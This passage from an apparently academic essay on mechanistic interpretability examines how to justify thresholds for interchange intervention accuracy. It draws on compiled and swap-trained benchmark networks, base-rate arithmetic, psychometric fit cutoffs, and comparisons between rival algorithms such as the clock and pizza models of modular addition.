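Shi and colleagues suggest that their minimality test provides a principled threshold where others had to try out different values. They mention an automated method for finding circuits, ACDC, whose users choose how much a connection must matter for the method to keep it. The minimality test derives this cutoff from the effects of random connections. But it does so with a quantile of 0.9, which is itself a convention. (This 0.9 is a share of random removals or circuits, and has no connection with an IIA of 0.9.)

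The number of random circuits also affects how hard the test is to pass. With a quantile of 0.9 and a significance level of 0.05, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits, but only about 90.5 percent of 10,000. With fewer than 29 random circuits, it can't pass even if it beats them all. With a quantile of 0.99, passing requires at least 299 random circuits.

Shi and colleagues give one reason for choosing a particular quantile. A large random circuit will sometimes contain the whole candidate circuit, and should then be about as faithful as the candidate. If a fraction η of random circuits contain the candidate, even an ideal candidate can be expected to beat only a fraction 1 − η of the random circuits, so 1 − η is the strictest reasonable quantile. This upper limit depends on the network and the sampling method, and one can estimate it by drawing random circuits. But in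 their experiments they used 0.9 throughout.

The significance level has a clearer meaning, because it is the rate at which systems that fit the null hypothesis will pass. But it doesn't measure how often a network that implements a different algorithm will pass, and such a network could pass nearly every time.

Defenders of these tests can accept most of this. Méloux and colleagues themselves call correcting dead-salmon artefacts "a very low bar for interpretability". They want researchers to state which alternatives a result rules out and which it doesn't. A comparison with randomised networks rules out only that the analysis would have done as well on a random computation. That possibility is worth ruling out, given how well the untrained Pythia models scored. On this view, the comparison just removes a class of false positives, so Meehl's objection applies only to people who treat a pass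 as confirmation of the algorithm.

The reply is convincing, but accepting it means giving up the original proposal that exceeding a null model's score is enough to show implementation. The highest score among the randomised networks becomes a minimum that the network's score has to exceed before a researcher can claim implementation. If it doesn't exceed that minimum, the researcher still can't conclude that the algorithm is absent, because the search may have been too flexible. Ruling out a different algorithm would require null models that solve the task another way, and a network with random weights doesn't solve it at all.

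## Thresholds calibrated on networks whose algorithm is known

Medical researchers choose the cutoff for a blood test by trying it on people who have the disease and people who don't. Researchers could choose a threshold for IIA in the same way. They would use the same procedure to score networks that implement an algorithm and networks that don't, then put the threshold where it best separates the two groups. The second group could include networks that, unlike randomised networks, solve the task but use a different algorithm. Known cases are hard to find because nobody knows for certain which algorithm an ordinary trained network implements. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists a wider suite of networks with known explanations among the field's needs.

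### Programs compiled into weights

One solution is to write the algorithm first and build the network from it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Some operations work on each input position separately, and others move information between positions. The compiler works out which values each variable can take, builds a piece of network for each operation, and assembles the pieces into layers. Each variable gets directions in the network's internal state that no other variable uses.

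At each position in a string, one of the programs computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The compiled network's state has 14 dimensions: twelve hold the input, one records whether the current letter is "x", and one holds the fraction. Since the alignment comes with the network, swapping the "x" variable should produce the result that follows from the program every time, apart from small numerical errors. The two compiled circuits in Shi and colleagues' tests were true cases of this kind.

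Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones, and most of their weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the state into fewer dimensions. The compressed network for a program that sorts numbers was nearly perfect at the task, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The program computes each number's place in the sorted list and then moves the number there. The original network represents the place by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed network seems to store it as a single number.

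Lindner and colleagues conclude that the program is no longer an exact ground truth for the compressed network. One could reply that the variable is the same and that a different alignment would allow for its new encoding. A modest change to a compiled network therefore made it unclear whether the network still implements the program.

### Networks trained on swaps

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced interchange intervention training, which is another source of known cases. The researcher chooses an algorithm and an alignment before training, then at each step performs the same swap on the algorithm and the network and adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to the algorithm's. DAS instead keeps the network fixed and adjusts the alignment. If training reduces the error to zero on every pair of inputs,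 the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

Their smallest example is a network with two hidden neurons that computes "p and q". It answers all four inputs correctly but fails six of the 32 possible swaps, so its IIA is 81.25 percent. That is only 6.25 points above the 75 percent it would score if swaps had no effect. The algorithm predicts "true" for eight of the swaps, and the network outputs "true" for only two of those. After one step of training on swaps, the network matches the algorithm on all 32.

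A larger experiment used pictures of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top left digit determines which of the other three the network should report. The training data left out certain digits in certain places, and the test data used them there. Geiger and colleagues compared ordinary training with training on swaps, and also with training on extra pictures made by exchanging quarters between existing ones. The table gives percentages:

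| Training method | Accuracy, test data | IIA, training data | IIA, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Extra pictures | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| Swaps | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |

If the first network doesn't implement the algorithm and the third does, any threshold between 21 and 94 percent separates them on the test data. The experiment gives no reason to prefer 90 percent to 50. The second network would narrow the range, but it never trained on internal swaps, and nobody can say whether it learned the algorithm without them. Its high IIA can't settle this, because the networks used for calibration must be classified before their scores are considered.

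Training on swaps doesn't always produce a network that implements the algorithm either. In a navigation task, networks trained this way had an IIA of about 71 percent on commands with new combinations involving colour, but only about 5 percent when the target lay in a new direction.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found a further problem with the parts of the network that the alignment leaves out. Suppose that the adding network has two extra neurons, one carrying a and one carrying −a, and that the output layer adds both to the total. They cancel out, so swapping S from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) still gives 12. But swapping only the first extra neuron changes the output from 6 to 9, although no step in the algorithm corresponds to that neuron.

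Networks that Gupta and colleagues trained by the original method had an IIA of 100 percent, yet parts outside the intended circuit still affected the output. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these networks don't correctly implement the circuits. The definition of causal abstraction is more lenient, since it doesn't cover interventions on parts that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Whether a network implements an algorithm can therefore depend on the definition used. No threshold on IIA can settle such a case, because the score is already perfect.

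Their stricter training method also swaps the unaligned parts and penalises the network if its answer changes. They used it to build a benchmark of 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the "Mary and John" circuit. They trained the 16 main networks until IIA was 100 percent on validation data and swapping unaligned parts never changed the output.

Researchers can't learn from these networks what a true case normally scores, because only networks with a perfect score were included. To calibrate a threshold usefully, they would have to hide the alignment and see what score a search such as DAS finds without it. The benchmark aligns variables with whole components, such as attention heads. Gupta and colleagues suggest that future networks could use finer alignments, which would make it possible to test DAS. They ranked circuit-finding methods on the current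 networks by performance across all cutoffs, so they didn't have to choose one.

### Error rates and base rates

Suppose that researchers had enough known cases and found a threshold that 95 percent of true cases and 10 percent of false ones pass. How likely a claim is to be true after passing also depends on how many of the claims being tested are true. If $s$ is the share of true cases that pass, $f$ the share of false cases that pass, and $\pi$ the share of candidates that are true (the base rate), then

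$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If 100 of 1,000 candidates are true, 95 of those and 90 of the 900 false ones pass, so a candidate that passes is only 51 percent likely to be true. With the same threshold, that likelihood is about 90 percent if half of the candidates are true and 9 percent if one in a hundred is.

Nobody knows the base rate of true claims about algorithms in networks. It is probably higher for hypotheses that a researcher has developed by studying a network for months than for hypotheses that a program has generated by the hundred. The same score on the same network could then justify the claim in the first case but not in the second. This is hard to accept if the threshold is meant to be part of the definition of "implements", but less so if it is a rule for deciding what to believe, because prior evidence should affect that decision.

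If one candidate in ten is true and researchers want 95 percent of the claims that pass to be true, at most about 0.56 percent of false cases may pass. To show with 95 percent confidence that a threshold meets this limit, they would need to test about 540 independent false cases and find that none passes. A higher threshold would let fewer false cases through but also reject more true ones, and which mistake is worse depends on what the claim is for.

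### Thresholds fixed before the test

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) proposes a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Before generating test data, researchers derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism and fix the rule for testing it. They then intervene on the mechanism, with controls for other explanations. Finally, they check whether the claim still holds under different conditions, without adjusting any settings.

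Bugaud tried the procedure on "input-invariant dimensions" in Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Bugaud, in *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, gives the rule by which such a network updates its state:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(W_{hh}h_t + u_{x_t})$$

Here $h_t$ is the current state, $W_{hh}$ is a matrix of weights, and $u_{x_t}$ is the contribution of the symbol the network is reading. The tanh function is nearly flat for large positive or negative values. A dimension in that range will hardly change whichever symbol comes next, which is presumably why it is input-invariant. It could then store a fact for a long time, such as whether a certain pattern has already occurred.

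On 300 fresh networks, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one 97 percent of the time. At the threshold fixed in advance, 97.8 percent of the networks that passed were positive cases (the precision), and 92.0 percent of positive cases passed (the recall). Bugaud tested 15 candidate hypotheses against preregistered thresholds and rejected 13. All 393 edits to the weights of the proposed mechanism caused a break. In the last stage, the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

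The precision would be different in a population with a different base rate. If half of the 300 networks were positive cases, about 2 percent of the negative ones passed, and the same rule would have a precision of only 83 percent in a population where one network in ten was positive. Bugaud could calculate precision and recall because each prediction turned out to be right or wrong, but no later event shows whether a network computes a + b before adding c.

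Fixing a threshold in advance prevents researchers from lowering it after a disappointing result. In *ObserverBench* (2026), researchers planned to analyse which attention heads help the language model Qwen copy a value from its prompt, but first required Qwen to pick the right value from three candidates 95 percent of the time. Qwen scored 92.97 percent, so they stopped before looking at any intervention results. Rather than lower the threshold for the second version, they restricted the study to prompts on which Qwen picked the right value by a sufficient margin, and narrowed their question accordingly. About 85 percent of the new prompts qualified. The researchers recorded both protocols privately before seeing the outcomes, which they acknowledge isn't independent preregistration. This procedure would have made a 90 percent threshold just as binding, so it doesn't justify choosing 95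 percent.

### Fit cutoffs in structural equation modelling

Psychologists have more experience with calibrated thresholds. In structural equation modelling, a researcher proposes a model of how variables are related, including some, such as anxiety, that nobody can measure directly. The model implies how strongly the measured variables should vary together, and a fit index measures how well the data agree with this. One common index, the CFI, has a maximum of 1, and researchers used to accept a model if it scored above 0.90.

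Hu and Bentler (1999), in *Cutoff Criteria for Fit Indexes in Covariance Structure Analysis*, tested cutoffs for fit indexes by simulation. They generated data from models they had specified, fitted correct and incorrect models to the data, and counted how often each cutoff rejected each kind. All but one of the indexes they recommended needed a different cutoff from the conventional one. For the comparative fit index (CFI), they suggested a value close to 0.95. They warned about the limits of their results, but other researchers adopted the new cutoffs as general rules.

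*In search of golden rules* (Marsh, Hau and Wen, 2004) identified a problem in the simulations themselves. As samples grew, the cutoffs became much less likely to reject some of the incorrect models. These models fitted well enough to meet the new standards, so small samples had rejected them only because of random error. The same could happen with IIA. Suppose a network doesn't implement an algorithm but has a true score of 0.91. With 20 swaps, it fails a threshold of 0.9 about 55 percent of the time, but with 10,000 it almost always passes.

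The choice of false cases matters just as much. Wen and Hau (2008), in *Cutoff Values for Testing*, point out that a simulated cutoff depends on how far the incorrect models differ from the true one. In the adding network, a group of neurons scores 10 percent if it carries only a, so a threshold of 50 percent would easily exclude it. But a network that uses S except when a is 9, when it switches to memorised answers, would still pass just over 90 percent of random swaps. If it used memorised answers only when a and b are both 9, it would pass 99 percent. False cases can score arbitrarily close to 100 percent if the exception is made small enough. A calibrated threshold therefore depends on first deciding which deviations are serious enough to count.

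McNeish and Wolf proposed simulating new cutoffs for each model instead of using fixed ones. Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025) review four approaches to doing this. They explain that fixed cutoffs are valid only in settings similar to the original simulations, because fit indices also depend on features of the model, the data and the estimation method that are unrelated to whether the model is correct. But none of the four approaches includes a way to choose which index to use.

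Researchers who study networks could do something similar. To test whether a network adds a and b first, they could train two groups of networks with the same design as that network, one to add a and b first and the other to add b and c first. They would then run the same search for S on every network and see which threshold, if any, separates the groups. They would also find out if an alignment map is so flexible that both groups score 100 percent. The second group would need the stricter form of training, because its networks might otherwise also compute a + b somewhere outside the alignment. Gupta and colleagues trained most of their networks in one to eight hours on a single graphics card, so this is feasible for small networks. Building dozens of comparison networks for a language model would take far more computing.

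### Whether a threshold carries over to ordinary networks

Gupta and colleagues present some evidence that their strictly trained networks resemble ordinary ones. They compared both kinds with compiled networks on 11 tasks. In each network, they used ACDC to find a circuit, disabled everything outside it and measured the remaining accuracy. The results for ordinary networks correlated more closely with those for the strictly trained networks than with those for the compiled ones. In the example they show, the strictly trained network's weights were also distributed much more like those of an ordinary network.

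The strictly trained networks also differed from ordinary ones in having very small gradients, perhaps because training had continued until their scores were perfect. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. DAS also relies on gradients, so it might find worse alignments in these networks, which would make a threshold calibrated on them too low. When the researchers set components to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit did affect the output. They acknowledge that the intended circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate, though many researchers consider setting components to zero unreliable.

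Results can also fail to carry over between networks trained on the same kind of task. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* reports a test that uses a network's weights to certify that the network will handle much longer sequences than it was trained on. The test gave no false positives on simple recurrent networks that were large enough, but gave some on those that were too small. Among more elaborate recurrent designs, it certified only one of 20 GRU networks and none of 20 LSTM networks, even though the training method partly worked on them.

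Language models differ even more from the known cases. The networks in InterpBench are small and each performs one task. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their benchmark won't work on the largest models. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence about those models than failure is. A language model performs many tasks with the same components, so a swap may disturb other computations and lower the score of an algorithm the model does implement. Its internal state also has many more dimensions, which gives the search more ways to fit an algorithm the model doesn't implement. Both effects would bring the scores of true and false cases closer together, so a threshold probably has higher error rates on language models than on the networks used to calibrate it.

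## Comparing rival algorithms for the same network

A researcher who can't build comparison networks can still test several algorithms on the same network. A score then supports an algorithm only relative to its rivals. An IIA of 0.9 is good evidence for an algorithm if the most plausible alternative scores 0.3 on the same swaps, but it doesn't help to choose between them if the alternative also scores 0.9. The threshold applies to the difference between the two algorithms' scores, so no single score has to suit every task and network.

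### Diagnostic interventions

Suppose a researcher has found a part of the adding network that carries the sum of two inputs, but doesn't know whether that sum is a + b or b + c. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the first hypothesis predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. The second predicts 1 + 11, which is also 12, so this swap can't help the researcher choose. With the source (4, 5, 7), the predictions are 12 and 13, so the output will rule out at least one hypothesis.

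For a base (a, b, c) and a source (a′, b′, c′), the two hypotheses predict

$$a' + b' + c \qquad \text{and} \qquad a + b' + c'$$

The two algorithms predict the same output exactly when a and c change by the same amount (a′ − a = c′ − c). Every other swap is a diagnostic intervention, meaning an interchange intervention for which two rival algorithms predict different outputs.

With random digits, 93.3 percent of swaps are diagnostic. A part that carries b + c therefore scores only 6.7 percent when the researcher tests it for a + b, and almost any threshold would reject the wrong hypothesis. But the share of diagnostic swaps depends on the task and on how the researcher picks the sources. If each source differs from its base only in b, no swap is diagnostic and both hypotheses get a perfect score. If the network outputs only whether the total is at least 14, the wrong hypothesis scores 61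 percent, because both hypotheses predict the same output on that share of random swaps.

A wrong algorithm passes a threshold of 0.9 whenever it agrees with the right one on more than 90 percent of the tested swaps. If the algorithms agree on a share A of the swaps, and match the network on shares $d_1$ and $d_2$ of the diagnostic ones, then

$$\mathrm{IIA}_1 - \mathrm{IIA}_2 = (1 - A)(d_1 - d_2)$$

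Suppose the two algorithms agree on 95 percent of the swaps, and the network does what both predict on all of those. If the first algorithm matches the network on 90 percent of the remaining, diagnostic swaps and the second matches on 10 percent, their overall scores are 0.995 and 0.955. Both pass easily, only four points apart, even though the second algorithm is wrong on 90 percent of the swaps that distinguish them.

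The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her general account of evidence on a similar idea. She holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. The swap from (4, 5, 6) isn't a severe test of a + b against b + c, because the claim that the part carries a + b would pass even if the part carried b + c. But it is a severe test against the hypothesis that the part carries a alone, which predicts an output of 9. So a test is severe only against particular ways the claim could be false.

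A severe test can be small, because ten well-chosen swaps can be stronger evidence against a rival algorithm than thousands of swaps on which the rival and the tested algorithm agree. Suppose a network following the rival would match the tested algorithm on at most 10 percent of diagnostic swaps. The chance that this network would match on at least nine out of ten independent diagnostic swaps is less than one in 100 million.

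The formula assumes that the researcher swaps the same part of the network for both hypotheses. If the researcher runs DAS separately for each hypothesis, it may find one part that carries a + b and another that carries b + c, and both results could be correct. A diagnostic intervention shows what one part carries, but it can't rule out that another part carries something else. The researcher should also allow the same kinds of alignment map in both searches, since a flexible enough map could give either hypothesis a perfect score.

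### Comparisons on Alpaca and GPT-2

Wu and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind when they tested their four algorithms for the pricing task on Alpaca, a large language model. The two algorithms that check the amount against the prices scored 0.90 and 0.86, and the other two scored 0.70 and 0.72.

Diagnostic interventions for these algorithms are easy to find. Suppose the question is whether 5 dollars lies between 2 and 6 in the base input, and whether 3 dollars lies between 4 and 8 in the source input. If the swapped part records whether the amount is above the lower price, the answer should change from yes to no. If the part holds the price range, the answer should stay yes, because 5 lies between 4 and 8. An overall IIA averages over swaps like this one and swaps for which the two algorithms predict the same answer.

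Wu and colleagues also ran their search on the first layer of an untrained network of the same design. The alignments there scored between 0 and 0.69, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.66. The two losing algorithms therefore did hardly better on Alpaca than an algorithm can do on an untrained network. The winning algorithms' alignments also held up when the task changed. The algorithm with two price checks still scored 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant text before the question, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". The untrained network's alignments fell to zero in all of these tests.

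The difference between 0.90 and 0.86 is harder to interpret. The first algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the amount is above the lower price. The second adds another for the upper price. A network that implements the second algorithm also contains the variable in the first, so they aren't really rivals. Wu and colleagues suggest that the second scored slightly lower because aligning two variables at once is harder. A researcher who always chose the algorithm with the highest score would have to choose the first, which leaves out half of the mechanism.

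In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran into an extreme version of this problem. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. In every layer, they used DAS to look for each number, each sum of two numbers, and the total. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In the layers between, all the partial sums had intermediate scores, and X + Y scored highest. They think X + Y did best because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

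The algorithm whose only variable is the finished total scored perfectly in every layer. It predicts that after a swap the network will give the source's answer. In any network that solves the task, a researcher can produce this result by copying enough of the internal state from the source, whatever the network's algorithm is, so in Mayo's terms this was a test that the algorithm could hardly have failed. Pîslar and colleagues call this algorithm the trivial model, because it treats the whole computation as a black box.

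### Weighing fit against content

Pîslar and colleagues let a hypothesis combine several algorithms, each covering some of the inputs, and assign the remaining inputs to the trivial model. They measure the hypothesis's content by the share of inputs covered by a non-trivial algorithm, which they call its strength. To build a hypothesis, they test every pair of inputs in both directions and record how many of the two swaps succeed. For each algorithm, they then add inputs, starting with those whose swaps succeed most often, as long as the average success rate stays above a chosen IIA.

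They also tried this on a logic task with 64 inputs, such as "not (not X and Y)". One can evaluate the part in parentheses first, then apply the outer "not", or use De Morgan's laws to rewrite the expression as "X or not Y" and evaluate that. With a required IIA of 1, the best combination they describe covered 88 percent of the inputs, while neither of its two components alone covered 50 percent. With a required IIA of 0.8, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, so that threshold would have accepted them all, and differences appeared only at stricter levels.

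A combined hypothesis also has to specify which inputs belong to which algorithm. If there are 1,000 inputs and three algorithms, an arbitrary assignment takes about 1,585 bits to write down. Strength doesn't count this cost, so a hypothesis can become stronger by listing exceptions. Description length does count it. The earlier rule for penalising complicated alignment maps can include the bits that describe the algorithm too, and the hypothesis with the lowest total wins:

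$$\text{total}(H) = \text{bits}(H) + \text{bits}(\text{alignment}) + \text{bits}(\text{results} \mid H, \text{alignment})$$

Recording a result takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits if the hypothesis gave it a probability of $p$, so surprising results take more bits. The adding network has 28 possible outputs, from 0 to 27. Suppose the researcher swaps one part 100 times. The table compares a hypothesis that makes no prediction about this part with two that do. It assumes that each hypothesis specifies its own success rate and divides the remaining probability equally among the other outputs.

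| Hypothesis | Correct predictions | Bits to record the results |
|---|---|---|
| No claim about the part | none made | 481 |
| A variable that fits half of the swaps | 50 | 338 |
| A variable that fits most of the swaps | 90 | 94 |

The black-box algorithm loses its advantage here because it has to account for swaps that the other hypotheses predict. The third hypothesis saves about 386 bits compared with the first, so it wins if its variable and alignment take fewer bits than that to describe.

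In practice, describing the alignment may take far more bits than describing the algorithm. Wu and colleagues' rotation for Alpaca has 16.8 million numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about 268 million bits, while a swap with only two possible answers can save at most one bit. One could shorten the description by giving only the directions the alignment uses, at lower precision, but the result would depend heavily on these choices. Comparing two rivals is more reliable because, if their alignments are the same size, the bits for the alignments cancel out and the result depends only on the algorithms and their predictions.

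Bayesian comparison weighs fit against content in a similar way. It starts with the odds between two hypotheses before the test and multiplies them by how much better one predicted the results D:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)}$$

Suppose each addition hypothesis allows a 10 percent error rate, again spread evenly over the other 27 outputs. If the network outputs 12 on the swap where the predictions were 12 and 13, the last fraction is 0.9 divided by 0.1/27, or 243. A researcher who thought b + c ten times as likely as a + b beforehand should now favour a + b by about 24 to 1. On the swap where both hypotheses predicted 12, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A hypothesis that makes less precise predictions spreads its probability over more outputs, so each success raises its odds by less.

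The two methods give the same ranking if each hypothesis's initial probability is halved for every bit in its description. They also share a weakness, because someone has to choose the initial odds or the language in which to count bits. Facts about the network can guide that choice. For example, GPT-2 processes text from left to right, which is a reason to expect X + Y before looking at any swaps. With enough diagnostic interventions, moderate disagreements about the initial odds stop mattering. But if two algorithms make all the same predictions, they can be ranked only by their initial odds.

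### When several algorithms fit perfectly

This happens often in very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It can be computed as "p or q, but not both" or as "p without q, or q without p", which use different intermediate variables. The networks were small enough for the researchers to try every group of neurons instead of relying on a search such as DAS.

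A network with two hidden layers of three neurons had perfect alignments with both of the candidate algorithms tested. After redundant alignments were discarded, 159 with an IIA of 1 remained. When the experiment was repeated on networks of different sizes, fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. The median number rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number of alignments fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, but adding more than four functions made no significant further difference.

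These counts somewhat overstate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may copy a variable from one layer to the next. Exclusive or also has only four inputs, apart from the random noise that the researchers added. That gives 16 pairs of base and source inputs, few of which can distinguish two algorithms. Still, both algorithms met even a threshold of 100 percent in the same network.

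Preferring the simpler algorithm doesn't settle which one the network implements. Méloux and colleagues ask why we should reject an explanation because it has one more component than a completely different one, and they report that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments. Description length also gives only weak grounds for choosing, since an additional logic gate might add three bits, which corresponds to odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the simpler algorithm.

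Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, has a related limit. The researcher replaces part of a network's state with the state from another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then measures how much of the network's performance remains. If the hypothesis is that a part carries a + b, the researcher can replace its state on (1, 2, 3) with its state on (2, 1, 8), because a + b is 3 for both inputs, and the output should stay at 6.

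If the part holds a and b separately and the network adds them later, the replacement still has no effect on the output, so the hypothesis that the part carries the sum passes. If the part carries only the sum, the hypothesis that it holds a and b separately also passes, because it allows replacements only between inputs with the same a and the same b, and these change nothing. Causal scrubbing on this part therefore can't distinguish the two hypotheses, although they differ on where the addition happens.

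Ordinary interchange interventions on the whole part can't separate the two hypotheses either, since both predict a′ + b′ + c. The researcher has to swap something smaller. If the part holds a and b separately, the researcher should be able to replace a and leave b alone. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), this would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Geiger and colleagues' second search on BERT used this method to split an apparent relation between two words into separate representations of the words. Two algorithms that look equivalent may therefore differ only on interventions that nobody has tried yet.

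### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have found such differences in networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. The networks represent each number as a point on a circle. Earlier researchers had found a network that adds the angles of the two points, a method Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm.

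They found that other networks average the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre. The network can therefore compute the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the average, which is why they call this the pizza algorithm. The algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the points for 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do the points for 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

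For inputs a and b, each algorithm gives every possible answer r a score (a logit), and the network picks the answer with the highest one:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-r)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \Big|\cos\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big| \cos\big(w(a+b-r)\big)$$

Here w is 2πk/59, where k is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the pizza formula doesn't depend on r, so both formulas give the same answer for every pair of inputs. They differ in how far that answer's score exceeds the others, because the pizza formula's scores shrink when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. A test that counts only correct answers can't detect this difference.

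Zhong and colleagues took a network without ordinary attention and restricted its inputs to a single circle. The clock formula explained about 75 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and the pizza formula explained about 99 percent. Most of the variation that the clock formula left unexplained was therefore systematic. Someone who had considered only the clock formula might have accepted 75 percent as a reasonable result.

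"The Clock and the Pizza" introduces two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first is how similarly small changes to the two inputs affect the output. The effects should be the same in a pizza but generally not in a clock. The network without ordinary attention scored 99 percent and a standard one scored 33 percent. The second is how little the score for the correct answer depends on the distance between a and b. It was 0.17 for the first network and 0.85 for the second. Pizza networks typically fall below 0.4 and clock networks above it. That cutoff is easier to defend than an IIA of 0.9, because it lies between the values that two specific rivals produce.

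Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several of its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its own version of the circle, and several groups together leave only one strong candidate.

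This description is more abstract than the other two, so it is harder to refute, but it still predicts that the number of different circles a network needs will grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus (59 in the earlier experiments). McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks of a simpler design.

The two papers are compatible if one states the level of description. Zhong's measures can distinguish adding angles (the clock algorithm) from averaging points (the pizza algorithm), so these are rival algorithms at that level. Showing that a network "implements the clock algorithm" therefore requires evidence against the pizza algorithm. Showing only that it combines evidence from several circles doesn't, because both kinds of network can do that.

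### Testing whether two networks share an algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare networks without first identifying the algorithm either one implements. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they create variants of each network by changing components that don't contribute to the task. They then check whether a network's internal states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. Their measure, congruity, is 1 if these similarities can't be used to tell the two networks' variants apart and 0 if they always can.

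For a test with known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 networks for each program, all at least 96 percent accurate. Networks that shared a program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

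On the "Mary and John" sentences, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between them. This matches earlier findings that the two families use different circuits, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

A researcher could use this method to choose between rival algorithms by building networks that implement each one and finding out which group the network under study resembles. But they would still have to decide whether a congruity of 0.43 means the same algorithm, which again depends on the level of description. The four sorting programs are one algorithm if it is described as "sort the list and then check it". Sun and Toneva also show that when an algorithm is so abstract that very different networks implement it, similarity between their internal states is no longer informative. The researcher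 also needs to know which components matter for the task, so the method can't replace the search for a circuit.

### The best of a poor set

In every comparison so far, the winning algorithm could be wrong because the right one wasn't among the candidates. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this objection to inferring that the best available explanation is true, since it may only be the best of a bad lot. The objection is strong here because nobody can list all the possible algorithms. Pîslar and colleagues point out that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add steps that do nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only the algorithms they thought of, and Zhong and colleagues found networks that fit neither the clock algorithm nor the pizza algorithm.

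Description length and Bayesian comparison don't remove the problem. In the table for the adding network, the hypothesis that was wrong half the time still needed far fewer bits than making no claim. A Bayesian can add the hypothesis that some unlisted algorithm is correct, but then needs the probability of the results under that hypothesis, and there is no clear way to calculate it.

Swaps on which the rivals agree can show that all of them are wrong, although they can't favour one over another. If the part of the adding network carries only a, the swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) gives 9, but both hypotheses predicted 12. Researchers should therefore report one score for the diagnostic swaps and another for the swaps on which all the candidates agree. If the second score is low, the right algorithm is probably missing from the set, or the alignment is poor. A high second score is only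 limited evidence that the set includes the right algorithm, because an unlisted algorithm could make the same predictions on those swaps.

The second score also needs a minimum, and comparing rivals doesn't justify setting it at 0.9 or any other value. Comparison can justify the claim that a network fits one algorithm much better than another. To conclude that the network implements that algorithm, a researcher must also assume that no serious rival is missing from the comparison and that the remaining failures don't matter.

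Lin and Liu want papers to state such assumptions. Under their proposal, a paper that makes a causal claim would say so in its abstract and name the strategy that supports the claim. It would also list its assumptions, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For the adding network, a paper could state that it considered only algorithms that add two digits first, permitted only rotations, and used swaps, 93 percent of which were diagnostic. A reader who suspected that the network used a lookup table would then know that nobody had tested for one.

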